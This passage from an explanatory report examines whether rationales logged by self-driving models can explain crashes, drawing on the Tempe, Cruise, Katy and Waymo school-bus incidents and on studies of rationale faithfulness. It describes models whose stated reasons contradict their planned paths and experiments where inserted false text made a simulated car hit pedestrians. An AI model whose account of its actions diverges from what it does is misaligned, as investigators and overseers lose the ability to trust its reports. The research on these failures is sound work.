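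The order covers only crashes, meaning physical impacts, so a robotaxi that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't trigger a report. Companies also can't report crashes they haven't heard about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB contacted it. NHTSA's database therefore partly reflects which companies find out about their cars' crashes. According to the NTSB, Tesla had filed about 85% of all Level 2 reports by the end of 2025, largely because its cars transmit crash data to the company.

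The company writes a free-text narrative for each report. If a car had produced a rationale, the company could quote it there, but the order doesn't require this.

### Tempe, 2018: a log of changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with an ADS that Uber was still developing, and an operator sat in the driver's seat (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

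Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers* reports from the NTSB's documents that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. A car at 40 mph covers about 100 metres in that time, more than enough to stop. But the software first classified her as a vehicle and then changed the classification several times.

Each change reset the tracking, according to *Blind Spot*, an article on the NTSB's findings, so the software kept detecting an object but lost the history that would have shown it moving towards the car's lane. With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to swerve around an obstacle it classified as stationary. Moments later it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan. Uber had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gently.

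This explains what caused the failure, and investigators did not need the car to state its reasons. The classification labels were useful because Uber's software was modular, so engineers could tell how each change in classification affected the path prediction. An investigator could check each step against the log and the design.

If the car had also written a rationale three seconds before impact, such as "keeping speed because the lane ahead is clear", that rationale might well have been faithful, since the software hadn't predicted that Herzberg would enter the lane. But it would have left out the tracking resets that led to the missed prediction, as well as Uber's own decisions. The NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and Fortune (2019) reports that the Uber unit had no formal safety plan and that the operator was watching a video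 on a mobile device.

An end-to-end driving model might not record any such labels. Investigators would then need a rationale more than they did in Tempe, but they would have less evidence to check it against.

Uber also told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Replaying the same scene through the revised software could test a claim close to this one, but investigators who can't run the software themselves depend on the company for the answer.

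### San Francisco, 2023: the video and the written report

On 2 October 2023, a vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

The second movement needed explaining because a car with a person underneath should stay still. The car's logs showed that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was trying to pull over out of traffic. Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact, so the fault was in how the software classified the collision.

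A rationale could have helped investigators here. If the car had written "pulling over after a side collision", the text would have misdescribed the crash but faithfully reported the software's mistake, leading investigators straight to it. "Pulling over to clear the lane" would also have been faithful, but it would have left out the mistake. Either way, investigators would have needed the collision-detection log to confirm what the software had registered and when.

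According to a consent order between NHTSA and Cruise, the company gave the agency a video on 3 October showing what happened after the impact. Later that day, it filed a written crash report with an incomplete narrative. Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* says that two of Cruise's crash reports failed to disclose details of what happened after the impact.

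Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to submit a plan for improving its compliance, according to *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* (Chapman, 2024) and other coverage of the order. By then it had lost its California permit, recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software, and hired an outside law firm to investigate its dealings with regulators.

NHTSA penalised the omission even though it already had the video. A company that quoted rationales in a crash report would have the same duty to be complete. If it quoted an accurate rationale about braking for the pedestrian but left out those from the seconds when the car moved off again, every word in the report would be true, but readers would misunderstand what had happened.

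### Katy, 2026: the driver and the pedal

The main question about the crash in Katy, Texas, was who was controlling the car. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went straight through a junction at the end of a residential street, crossed a lawn and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had been using the self-driving feature. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he also said he had passed out.

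Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, responded on X within days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as saying that the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, that the car reached 73 mph, and that the pedal was still down after the crash.

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (15 July 2026), states that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system, and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was traveling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. The NTSB based these findings on electronic data recovered from the car. It has not yet determined the probable cause, and NHTSA is conducting its own special crash investigation.

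The driver's account was partly right, since he had switched the system on, but it left out the override, which a single sensor reading showed. Unlike a stated reason, the pedal reading doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of events. Investigators can also check it against the car's speed and security-camera footage, both of which would look different if the pedal had been up. But the reading can't show why he pressed the pedal. He might have been unconscious, as he told police, or he might have confused the pedals or meant to accelerate.

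A log of rationales would have been little help with that and could have misled investigators. If the system had kept planning while the driver held the pedal down, it might have logged "slowing for the end of the road", describing a trajectory the car wasn't following. Anyone reading rationales from a car with a human driver also needs the override record.

In the Katy case, Tesla also published crash data before the investigators did. The data favoured Tesla, and the NTSB's findings agreed with it. The NTSB could check a pedal reading because it measures a physical quantity. A sentence from Tesla's driving model explaining why the software was blameless would have been much harder to check.

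### Austin, 2026: a question and an answer

An incident in Austin comes closest to a case in which text from an automated car helped to explain what it did. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. A Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

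The robotaxi then sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person who can give a driverless car information or advice. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The robotaxi drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

The agent's "No" came from outside the car and was an input to the decision, and Waymo's engineers can say what their software does when it receives that answer. A driving model's rationale is also a short piece of text about why a car might or might not stay put, but the model generates that text itself, and the text may have no influence on the trajectory.

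The order of events fits this, since the car stopped, sent its question, waited, and moved after receiving the answer. That sequence doesn't prove that a "Yes" would have kept the car stopped, and other Waymo cars have passed school buses after first stopping. But Waymo could test whether it would have by replaying the incident with the answer changed to "Yes". The results of a similar test on a model's rationale are harder to interpret, because the edited rationale would contradict the camera images.

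The question is also useful evidence, though it supports fewer conclusions. It suggests that the software had detected a possible school bus but had not determined whether the signals were on. It doesn't show what probability the software assigned to this, or what the agent could see on the screen. Investigators can interview the agent, which they can't do with a driving model.

The NTSB published the exchange within two months of the incident, with Waymo as a party to the investigation. The standing order would not have revealed the exchange, because there was no crash. The Austin school district had cameras on its buses and had been reporting violations since the start of the school year.

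Finding the cause of one incident doesn't establish the cause of the others. Waymo announced a recall in December 2025 and said that a software update to keep its cars stationary near school buses had reached the whole fleet by mid-November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents happened after the update. The school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta another six. Some may also involve a wrong answer from an agent, and others may come from the driving software alone. NHTSA now has to find the causes of the incidents that followed the update, and it will have no exchange to read for any in which the car didn't ask for help.

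### What the NTSB wants cars to record

The NTSB has asked for better data since its 2017 report on a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, where a car under automated control hit a truck. It asked the Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand such crashes, including who or what was in control, and how often and for how long the driver and the system acted. It asked NHTSA to require new vehicles with automated control to record that data, to give investigators ready access to it, and to set a standard format for reporting it.

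The NTSB marked the responses unacceptable in 2020 and repeated its request for standardised data in its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). In late 2024, NHTSA's regulatory agenda included a first step towards adding partial-automation data to Part 563, but the agency dropped it in 2025.

In the BlueCruise report of March 2026, the NTSB called the inaction "alarming". It closed all three Williston recommendations as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded" and issued two new ones to NHTSA. The first would require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of reportable crashes. The second would amend Part 563 so that these cars record at least:

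- whether the system was available
- whether it was engaged, or had refused to engage
- what alerts it gave the driver
- any faults in it or in related systems, such as automatic emergency braking.

The list doesn't include the system's reason for a manoeuvre. Nor does it explicitly include the hazards the system detected, although the same report names hazard detection among the critical information that investigators can't reliably get. The new recommendation also applies only to Level 2 passenger cars, so it wouldn't help investigate a robotaxi crash. After nine years of asking, the NTSB is still trying to get a record of whether the system was on, so it seems unlikely to make recording reasons a priority. NHTSA has shown no sign of requiring them unprompted.

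### What the public can't read

NHTSA publishes the crash reports it receives under the standing order, but companies may claim that three fields contain confidential business information: the version of the automation software, whether the car was inside its permitted operating conditions, and the narrative. A company must mark the specific words it wants to withhold from the narrative and send NHTSA a justification, which the agency may reject.

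*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two reports in which Tesla had redacted all three fields. Both concern a Model 3 that stopped in a live freeway lane in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit the stationary cars, and both drivers died. The news site Electrek had matched the reports to the crashes. The published versions confirm that driver assistance was engaged and that the cars were at 0 mph, but they do not give Tesla's account of why the cars had stopped. The Dutch authority that approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 has also sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

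NHTSA receives the full text, but the redactions limit what everyone else can check. They aren't evidence that the software was at fault. In Katy, Tesla released pedal data within days that cleared its software, while in these two cases it withheld the narrative and even the software version. A company could likewise publish the rationales that help it and claim confidentiality for the rest. Without the software version, outside researchers couldn't tell which model to test.

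## How well do rationales match what driving models do?

At the all-way stop, the camera images would show whether the SUV and the pickup were there, and the planned trajectory would show whether the model was going to stop. Someone has to change the text or the scene and run the model again to find out whether the text affected the braking.

Researchers have tested the rationales of several driving models whose weights are public. In the Alpamayo models, the objects named in the text are usually present in the scene, but the text omits a lot. Agreement between the text and the manoeuvre ranges from about 90% to no better than chance, depending on the model and the measure used. Changing the meaning of the text clearly changes Alpamayo-1.5's path but has much less effect on the other models.

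A rationale can be faithful without affecting what the car does. If a pickup causes a model both to brake and to mention the pickup in its rationale, the rationale gives the real reason, even though the model would still brake if the text were deleted. Researchers can test whether the rationale affects the driving by editing the text, and whether the pickup does by removing it from the images. An investigator would usually care more about the pickup's effect, but most of the published numbers come from editing the text.

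### Does the text match the scene?

In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded driving clips, changing only the random seed. They compared the 300 outputs with the dataset's labels for nearby objects and with the planned paths. Their main result is an "overall fidelity" of 42.5%, the average of 35.3% for objects and 49.6% for manoeuvres over the 282 outputs that had object labels to compare with. The abstract instead presents this figure as how often the text matches the scene.

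The object score is hard to interpret because of its formula:

score = (objects both named and present) / (objects either named or relevant)

In a scene with a car ahead, a car in the next lane, cross traffic and a pedestrian on the pavement, a text that correctly gives only the car ahead as the reason for slowing would score one in four. NVIDIA's labelling rules require such texts, so the score counts deliberate omissions as well as mistakes.

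The rate of invented objects is more useful, and Mayumu and colleagues put it at 8.9% (25 instances). Mentions of a vehicle ahead were accurate 98.1% of the time, and mentions of crossing traffic 75.4%.

The paper also reports missed pedestrians in 94 of 282 outputs, and one clip can account for three of those 94. An output counted as a miss if the dataset recorded a person within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and within 15 metres to either side, but the text contained no matching keyword. Failing to mention someone walking along the pavement behind the car would therefore count. Some of the 94 may have involved people the car should have yielded to, but the paper doesn't separate those cases out.

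Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber AV Labs (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, avoided this problem by building scenes with only one thing to notice. Each had a single pedestrian, stopped car, traffic light or stop sign, in clear weather with no other traffic. They used the driving simulator CARLA to test Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5 and ORION, a model that answers a series of questions about the scene before it plans. Three language models labelled the texts by majority vote, and their labels agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 200.

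When a pedestrian was in the car's lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, 75.8% of Alpamayo-1.5's texts mentioned the person, compared with 25.4% of ORION's. At that distance, 59.8% of ORION's texts described things that weren't there, compared with 17.7% of Alpamayo-1.5's. When the car was within 10 metres of a red light, 54.0% of the ORION texts that mentioned the light gave the right colour.

These omissions are more worrying than the 94 above, because the person was in the lane and there was nothing else to write about. The Alpamayo models would probably do better on real roads, since they were trained on real footage and the simulator's images look different. ORION was trained on data from CARLA, so it should have performed at its best in these tests.

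The strongest evidence that the text depends on the images comes from Manalu and colleagues' *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They took the object that the text gave as the reason for the manoeuvre, erased it from every camera view, and reran the model. Their editing tool also removed shadows, reflections and glare that could have revealed the object. Five annotators rated a sample of the edits at 4.61 out of 5 on average, and the researchers excluded any case in which traces of the object remained.

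In one test, researchers removed an object named in a driving model's rationale and had the model write a new rationale. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA, a model that writes out its reasoning and then picks movements from a fixed vocabulary. In every case, the new rationale stopped treating the object as present, so the models were evidently not giving a stock explanation for the manoeuvre. However, a captioning program with no control over the car would also pass this test. The test also works only for rationales that name a single removable object, so it can't check one that cites a lane marking or the shape of the junction.

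### Does the text match the manoeuvre?

Manalu and colleagues next looked at unedited outputs. They took the scenes in which the text specified a move to the left or right and checked which side the planned path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM, a set of annotated street scenes, and in 66 of 74 from NVIDIA's recordings. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, which is about what guessing would give. For Alpamayo-1.5, the median endpoints of the "left" and "right" paths were 1 centimetre apart. For AutoVLA on DriveLM, they were 7.06 metres apart.

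The measurement doesn't support the conclusion that the Alpamayo models are wrong about their own direction half the time. Manalu and colleagues judged whether a path went left or right by the sideways position of its last point, and they mention no correction for bends in the road. The examples they print from Alpamayo are "nudges", small shifts around an obstacle, and a bend can easily move the last point further sideways than a nudge does.

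A car that drives a distance *d* along a bend of radius *R* ends up about *d*²/2*R* to the side of its original heading. At 50 km/h, a car covers 89 metres in Alpamayo's 6.4-second planning window. On a bend with a radius of 1 kilometre, which is gentle, the endpoint moves sideways by

89² / (2 × 1,000) ≈ 4 metres

If the car nudges 1 metre to the left on a right-hand bend like this, it still ends up 3 metres to the right, and the test counts a contradiction. The car would end up to the left only if the bend's radius exceeded about 4 kilometres. The test is also unreliable when a car nudges around a parked truck and then returns to its lane, because its final sideways offset is close to zero and could be to the left or the right.

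If the bends are unrelated to the nudges, these errors push the match rate towards 50%, where both Alpamayo models are. AutoVLA may have had an easier test. The 7-metre gap suggests that many of its stated directions were full turns, which an endpoint captures well. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, and an instruction to turn left could determine both the text and the path. Measuring each path against the centre of the lane would be fairer to the Alpamayo models.

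Some real mismatches remain. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. After Manalu and colleagues erased the truck, the text changed to say it was nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. They checked all the object-removal outputs for such cases by hand but don't report how many they found.

Mayumu and colleagues got the opposite result for Alpamayo-R1, with 100% agreement for nudges. They give numerical tests for stopping, slowing and turning but none for nudging, so it is unclear how they decided that a path matched. It is also still unclear whether Alpamayo's text gets left and right correct.

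Speed matters more in most crashes. In 37.9% of the cases where Alpamayo-R1's text stated that the car would stop, the path failed Mayumu and colleagues' test for stopping, which requires a speed below 0.5 m/s at the end of the path. A car that brakes from 50 km/h at a comfortable 2 m/s² needs 6.9 seconds to stop, so it would fail the test because it would still be moving at about 1.1 m/s when the path ends at 6.4 seconds. Some of the failures may be unfinished stops, and others may be paths on which the car barely slows down, which would be much more serious. Mayumu and colleagues don't report how many there were of each.

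Nguyen and colleagues scored agreement on speed more leniently, letting an ambiguous phrase match more than one action. ORION scored between 74% and 100% in every type of scene. Alpamayo-1.5 did well far from a hazard, but its score fell to 47% within 10 metres of a crossing pedestrian and to 13% at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car in its lane. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the Alpamayo models had braked early and were already moving very slowly while their text still called for slowing down. This kind of mismatch would hardly mislead an investigator.

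*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues that agreement between text and action is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. ORION is a good example, even though its text looks like the best evidence of the three on these scores.

### Does the text help cause the manoeuvre?

To test this, Manalu and colleagues replaced the model's text with an edited version and had it plan a new path from the same images, motion history and random seed. A model might react to any unfamiliar wording, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

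effect of an edit = D(edited path, original path) − D(paraphrase path, original path)

D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. For scale, Manalu and colleagues also blanked the cameras, which moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 3.28 metres on average. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the same model's response to blanked cameras, calculated from the researchers' reported distances.

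| Model and scenes | Decision reversed | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Text deleted | Meaningless filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA recordings | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA recordings | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 6.8% | 0.8% |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA recordings | 10.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 25.9% | 17.1% |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 16.6% |
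| ORION, DriveLM | −0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 7.4% | 8.0% |

In the reversals, a language model rewrote the decision, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right. The negations used a fixed template, such as one stating that the path was clear and the car did not need to stop.

Removing their text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than replacing it with the opposite decision. They seem to depend on having something where the text goes, but its meaning has little effect. Alpamayo-1.5 is the only model that responded substantially to all three changes of meaning, and its largest response to them was still only 19.46% of its response to blanked cameras.

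Blanking the cameras is drastic, so a fifth of its effect isn't negligible. But how closely the path followed the edited text depends on the manoeuvre. Reversing the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 0.64 metres on average and its endpoint by 2.1 metres. Two metres could be the full change required if the edit swapped a nudge to the left for one to the right, but it would be almost no response if the edit swapped stopping for carrying on. A car at 30 km/h travels 53 metres in 6.4 seconds, but only 17 metres if it brakes to a comfortable stop, a difference of 36 metres. The published averages combine both kinds of edit and measure only how far the path moved, not whether it moved in the direction the text described.

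Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text changed its path no more than paraphrasing the text did. The model produced much the same plan from the images and motion history alone. So a false text can push this model off course, but the model often doesn't need its own text to plan. In the notation used earlier, p(τ | o, r) is close to p(τ | o) when *r* is a text the model would normally write for that scene, but not when *r* contradicts the scene.

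Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the planned path changes in the direction the text implies. They inserted sentences into Alpamayo-1.5 as it drove along an empty simulated road. As a control, they reinserted the model's own text the same way, which did not change the planned path at all. Text about stopping for a pedestrian in the lane shortened the distance planned for the next 2 seconds by 0.35 metres, and text about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres. Text about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The braking effects built up when the car followed its plans. After 5.9 seconds of text about a stationary car that wasn't there, it had travelled 20.1 metres less than it otherwise would have. Alpamayo-R1's plans changed in the same directions, but the two braking texts shortened them by only 0.04 and 0.07 metres.

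ORION, by contrast, drove faster when Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about stopping for a pedestrian, averaging 8.17 m/s instead of 6.45 m/s. One of ORION's own texts made it slow down, and it slowed just as much after the researchers shuffled the words into nonsense. Repeating the word "depicts" 150 times in each answer shortened the distance it planned to travel in 3 seconds by 3.7 metres. ORION's text affects its driving, but not through its meaning. The text and the path agree so often because both respond to the same images.

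In the last experiment, obstacles were actually present on the simulated road, but Nguyen and colleagues inserted text stating that the road was clear and Alpamayo-1.5 should accelerate. With its own text, the car stopped every time. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane. Four runs per condition is very few, and Nguyen and colleagues call their effect sizes upper bounds because Alpamayo's vision is probably weaker on simulated images, which may increase the text's influence. Still, if a model writes a false rationale, that rationale could contribute to the car hitting someone. This is a reason to check the text before the car acts, as the monitor in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) is designed to do.

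### Models that ignore their own reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) got the most negative results in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, using mostly models they had trained themselves. They built about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs. Each example had camera images, a text listing the car's speed, recent path and route, and a written reason for the manoeuvre. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons after being shown the path the human driver went on to take.

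They then trained versions of the same model with parts of the data missing and compared their plans for the next 3 seconds on nuPlan's scoring scale, where higher is better. The version trained on all the data scored 92.56. Without the written reasons it scored 92.58, and without the reasons or the images it scored 92.92. With images and reasons but no speed, recent path or route, it scored only 54.56. The model planned as well without images as with them because over 3 seconds a car mostly continues what it is already doing.

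On its own, this shows only that learning to write reasons didn't improve the planning. Manalu and colleagues criticise the study for not changing the text of a finished model, but its current version includes such a test. Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the text with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. If the model had followed the new decision, its plans should have been much worse.

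They also mirrored the record of the car's recent sideways movement, so a drift to the left looked like a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre switched sides, but in every output they inspected, the text still gave reasons for the original direction, which was correct because the images hadn't changed. The rationale at the all-way stop could be wrong in the same way.

Song and colleagues also cite attention weights, which measure how heavily the model weights each part of its input. During planning, the last layer gave about 27% of its attention to the car's speed, recent path and route, 19% to the written reasoning and under 2% to the images. They take this as a sign that the reasoning hardly matters, but 19% isn't a small share. Attention also doesn't establish influence, so the replacement test is better evidence.

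In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) studied reasons that people supply to a model rather than reasons the model states. They showed GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it a slow cyclist on a road with a double solid line, and asked whether an automated car should overtake or stay behind. None of the three chose to overtake in 30 runs of each prompt. When the researchers added a list of 13 considerations, including safety, legality and comfort, and asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 chose to overtake in all 30 runs, as most experts in an earlier study had recommended.

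So text can change a decision when the decision is itself text. The model responded unevenly to particular considerations, though. More time before an oncoming car arrived made overtaking much more likely, as it should, but mentioning a passenger in a hurry made it less likely. The permitted length of the explanation also had a large effect. With a car approaching and a prompt to weigh both options, the model overtook in 28 of 30 runs when it could write freely and in none when it was limited to a few sentences.

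Suryana and colleagues checked 360 of the explanations, and all of them included a statement that crossing the line was illegal, whether or not the model went on to overtake. An investigator who found "overtaking here is illegal" in a log couldn't tell from that whether the model had decided to overtake. The study covers one traffic situation and models that choose between two options without planning a path. Suryana and colleagues also say they aren't claiming that the reasons caused the decisions.

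### Text that changes along with the path

Results were more favourable in a larger study, *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), which ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes, then again after adding noise, fog, darkness or glare to the images. When the disturbance changed the model's rationale, the path moved 21.8 metres, 5.3 times as far as the 4.1 metres when the rationale stayed the same. The paper's formula combines the shifts at all 64 points of a path, so the typical shift at any one point would be about 2.7 metres and 0.5 metres respectively.

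Both researchers work for NVIDIA, but the sample is large and they compared each pair of runs with the same random seed. The result is still a correlation, and a disturbance that hides a car can change the text and the path separately, as happens in ORION. The shared seed may also not remove all the randomness. If a new text is longer, the model draws more random numbers while writing it and could start planning from different noise, which would move the path even if the words had no influence.

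Priyadershi and Frtunikj also limited the model to a single token of text. Path error was 11.8% lower on average with the full text, but this improvement may come from the extra computation while the model writes rather than from the words. Manalu and colleagues found that replacing Alpamayo-R1's text with meaningless filler of the same length changed its path hardly more than paraphrasing the text did.

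Mayumu and colleagues ran a smaller version of this test by blurring the images and covering a tenth of each. The text and path both changed in 221 of 265 outputs, which they classify as faithful, and only the path changed in 38, which they call silent failures. These counts are difficult to use because changing the seed alone had already changed the text in 88 of the 100 clips, and the researchers report no repeat runs on clear images to show how many of the changes came from the blur.

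### Why the studies disagree

Manalu and colleagues call the link between text and path weak, while Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo-1.5's text "strongly causal". Much of this disagreement comes from how they measure the text's effect. One group compares it with the effect of blanking the cameras on real footage, and the other tests whether a sentence reliably moves the car in the right direction on an empty simulated road. Both find that Alpamayo-1.5 responds to meaning most consistently, that Alpamayo-R1 responds less, and that ORION doesn't respond in any sensible way.

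The studies also disagree about what faithful means. Mayumu and colleagues write the condition for a perfectly faithful model as

I(R; T | X) ≈ 0

where R is the text, T the trajectory and X the input. It means that once someone knows the input, the text tells them nothing more about the path. A model whose text is pure decoration meets this condition. A model whose text varies from run to run and steers the car fails it, although many people would call that model the more faithful one. The condition could show that the text adds nothing to the scene, but not that it gives the real reason for the manoeuvre.

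Training probably explains some of the differences between models. Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but it did not make the plans depend on the reasoning. They rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and correct formatting, but not paths that matched the text. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 paper describes a reward for that match. However, Manalu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both say that the public R1 weights were trained without reinforcement learning, while Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with it.

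That would fit Alpamayo-1.5's stronger response to its text, but this last stage of training may not be the only difference between the two models. Manalu and colleagues write that it is, whereas Nguyen and colleagues write that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. Either way, two models with the same basic architecture and nearly the same name gave quite different results.

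### What the studies leave untested

None of these studies used recordings from a real crash. The real footage comes from driving datasets, which consist mostly of uneventful trips, and all the collisions were simulated. Even the largest study included few rare situations, with only 14 left turns among its 1,996 scenes. Nguyen and colleagues' simulated scenes are simpler than most crashes, with one hazard at a time and good weather. Their result with the pedestrian at the kerb suggests that text has more influence when the hazard is hard to make out, which is also when a crash is more likely.

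The driving models tested are also publicly downloadable. No study covers Alpamayo 2 Super, the smaller student models that NVIDIA expects carmakers to use, or the software in Waymo's or Tesla's cars. GPT-4.1 is a commercial model, but it isn't a driving system. Outsiders may find even public models hard to test properly. Because of licensing restrictions, Nguyen and colleagues had to use a simulator unlike Alpamayo's training data, and they ask developers to repeat the tests on suitable footage.

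The biggest gap for investigators is causes missing from the text. Manalu and colleagues erased only the object named in the text. If a model braked for a shadow but wrote about a pedestrian, erasing the pedestrian might change the text but not the braking, and it wouldn't reveal the shadow. *What Do They See?* (2026) describes a broader method, which erases each detected object in turn and records which removals change the model's output. It could find an unmentioned car that mattered more than the one in the text. It would still miss the shadow, because the detector isn't designed to detect shadows, and the self-driving car's own motion history, which Song and colleagues found to matter most.

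## What could a recorded rationale establish about a particular crash?

In an invented crash, a driverless car hits a pedestrian who is crossing a dry city street. The car's driving model writes a rationale before it plans each trajectory, and the one logged three seconds before impact reads, "Slow down for the pedestrian crossing ahead." The car was travelling at a steady 40 km/h, and the recorder shows no braking until 0.8 seconds before impact, when the car brakes hard, at 8 m/s². It hits the pedestrian at 17 km/h.

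When the model wrote that text, the car was 31 metres from the point of impact. Moderate braking of 3 m/s² would have stopped it in 21 metres. When it braked 2.2 seconds later, it needed 7.7 metres to stop and had only 6.3. Investigators would want to know what went wrong during that delay.

They could draw four claims from the logged sentence, from the safest to the riskiest:

1. The system wrote this text at this time.
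2. The system had registered the pedestrian.
3. The system intended to slow down.
4. The pedestrian was the reason for what the car did.

### What would support each claim

A digital signature and a precise timestamp would come close to proving that the system wrote the text at the logged time, but they wouldn't show that the text was correct.

Investigators would start with the camera images to check whether the system had registered the pedestrian. If the images show one person on the crossing and another on the kerb, "the pedestrian" could mean either. Investigators could also compare the neighbouring rationales. A model that runs ten times a second would have written about 22 more before the car braked, and a pedestrian mentioned in all of them is less likely to be a mistake than one mentioned only once. The best test is to erase the person from the images, rerun the model, and see whether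 it still mentions a pedestrian.

Driving models sometimes write about things that aren't there. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked by hand 150 texts that Alpamayo 1.5 wrote in simulations reconstructed from real drives. In 43 of them, the images didn't support the stated reason. One text cited a lead vehicle that was in the next lane. The texts about yielding are particularly worrying, since only 3 of 8 passed all the checks, compared with 40 of 52 about following another vehicle. But eight is a tiny sample, and Yu and colleagues chose scenes for variety, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary driving.

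Investigators would also have to specify which part of the system had registered the pedestrian. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes tests in which Motional's car always stopped safely for a cyclist. Its perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit them. Separate rule-based safety systems stopped the car. If the car in the invented crash had a similar backup, the model that wrote the text may have played no part in the braking at 0.8 seconds.

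The claim that the system intended to slow down is about its plan, so the best evidence is the planned trajectory, followed by the record of brake requests. The text described the plan correctly if the trajectory from three seconds before impact slows down, but if it continues at 40 km/h, the text was wrong about the plan the car was following. Yu and colleagues found that for 26 of the 100 texts that passed their checks, the planned path didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the other 74.

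Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the invented crash, in *ReactBench-AD*. They inserted computer-generated pedestrians into real road footage, directly on the path that the recorded car went on to drive, and ran driving models on the footage with and without the pedestrian. For Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, the text changed in the vast majority of cases to slowing or stopping for the pedestrian, but most of the planned paths still hit the pedestrian. The lowest collision rate was 62%, for Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead.

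The inserted pedestrians weren't fully photorealistic, but an ordinary object detector found more than 97% of them in this footage, and the models' texts mentioned them. A more serious limitation is that Theodoridis and colleagues scored one plan at a time. A real car makes a new plan many times a second, and a later plan might have called for harder braking. In the invented crash, the car made new plans for 2.2 seconds and still didn't slow, so a single weak plan can't fully explain the crash.

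Researchers can also look for intention without text. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) scores a recorded encounter between a car and a pedestrian for evidence that the car was acting to bring about a collision. If the score is inconclusive, the method generates variations of the encounter and analyses those too. The result depends on cut-off values, which the paper calls "reasonable arbitrary choices" and recommends that all the parties agree on beforehand.

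The text gives the pedestrian as the reason for slowing down, but for 2.2 seconds the car didn't slow down, and no extra data can supply a manoeuvre in that time for the reason to explain. The reason could apply only to the braking at 0.8 seconds, which came long after the text. Investigators most want to know why the car kept going, and the text gives no reason for that.

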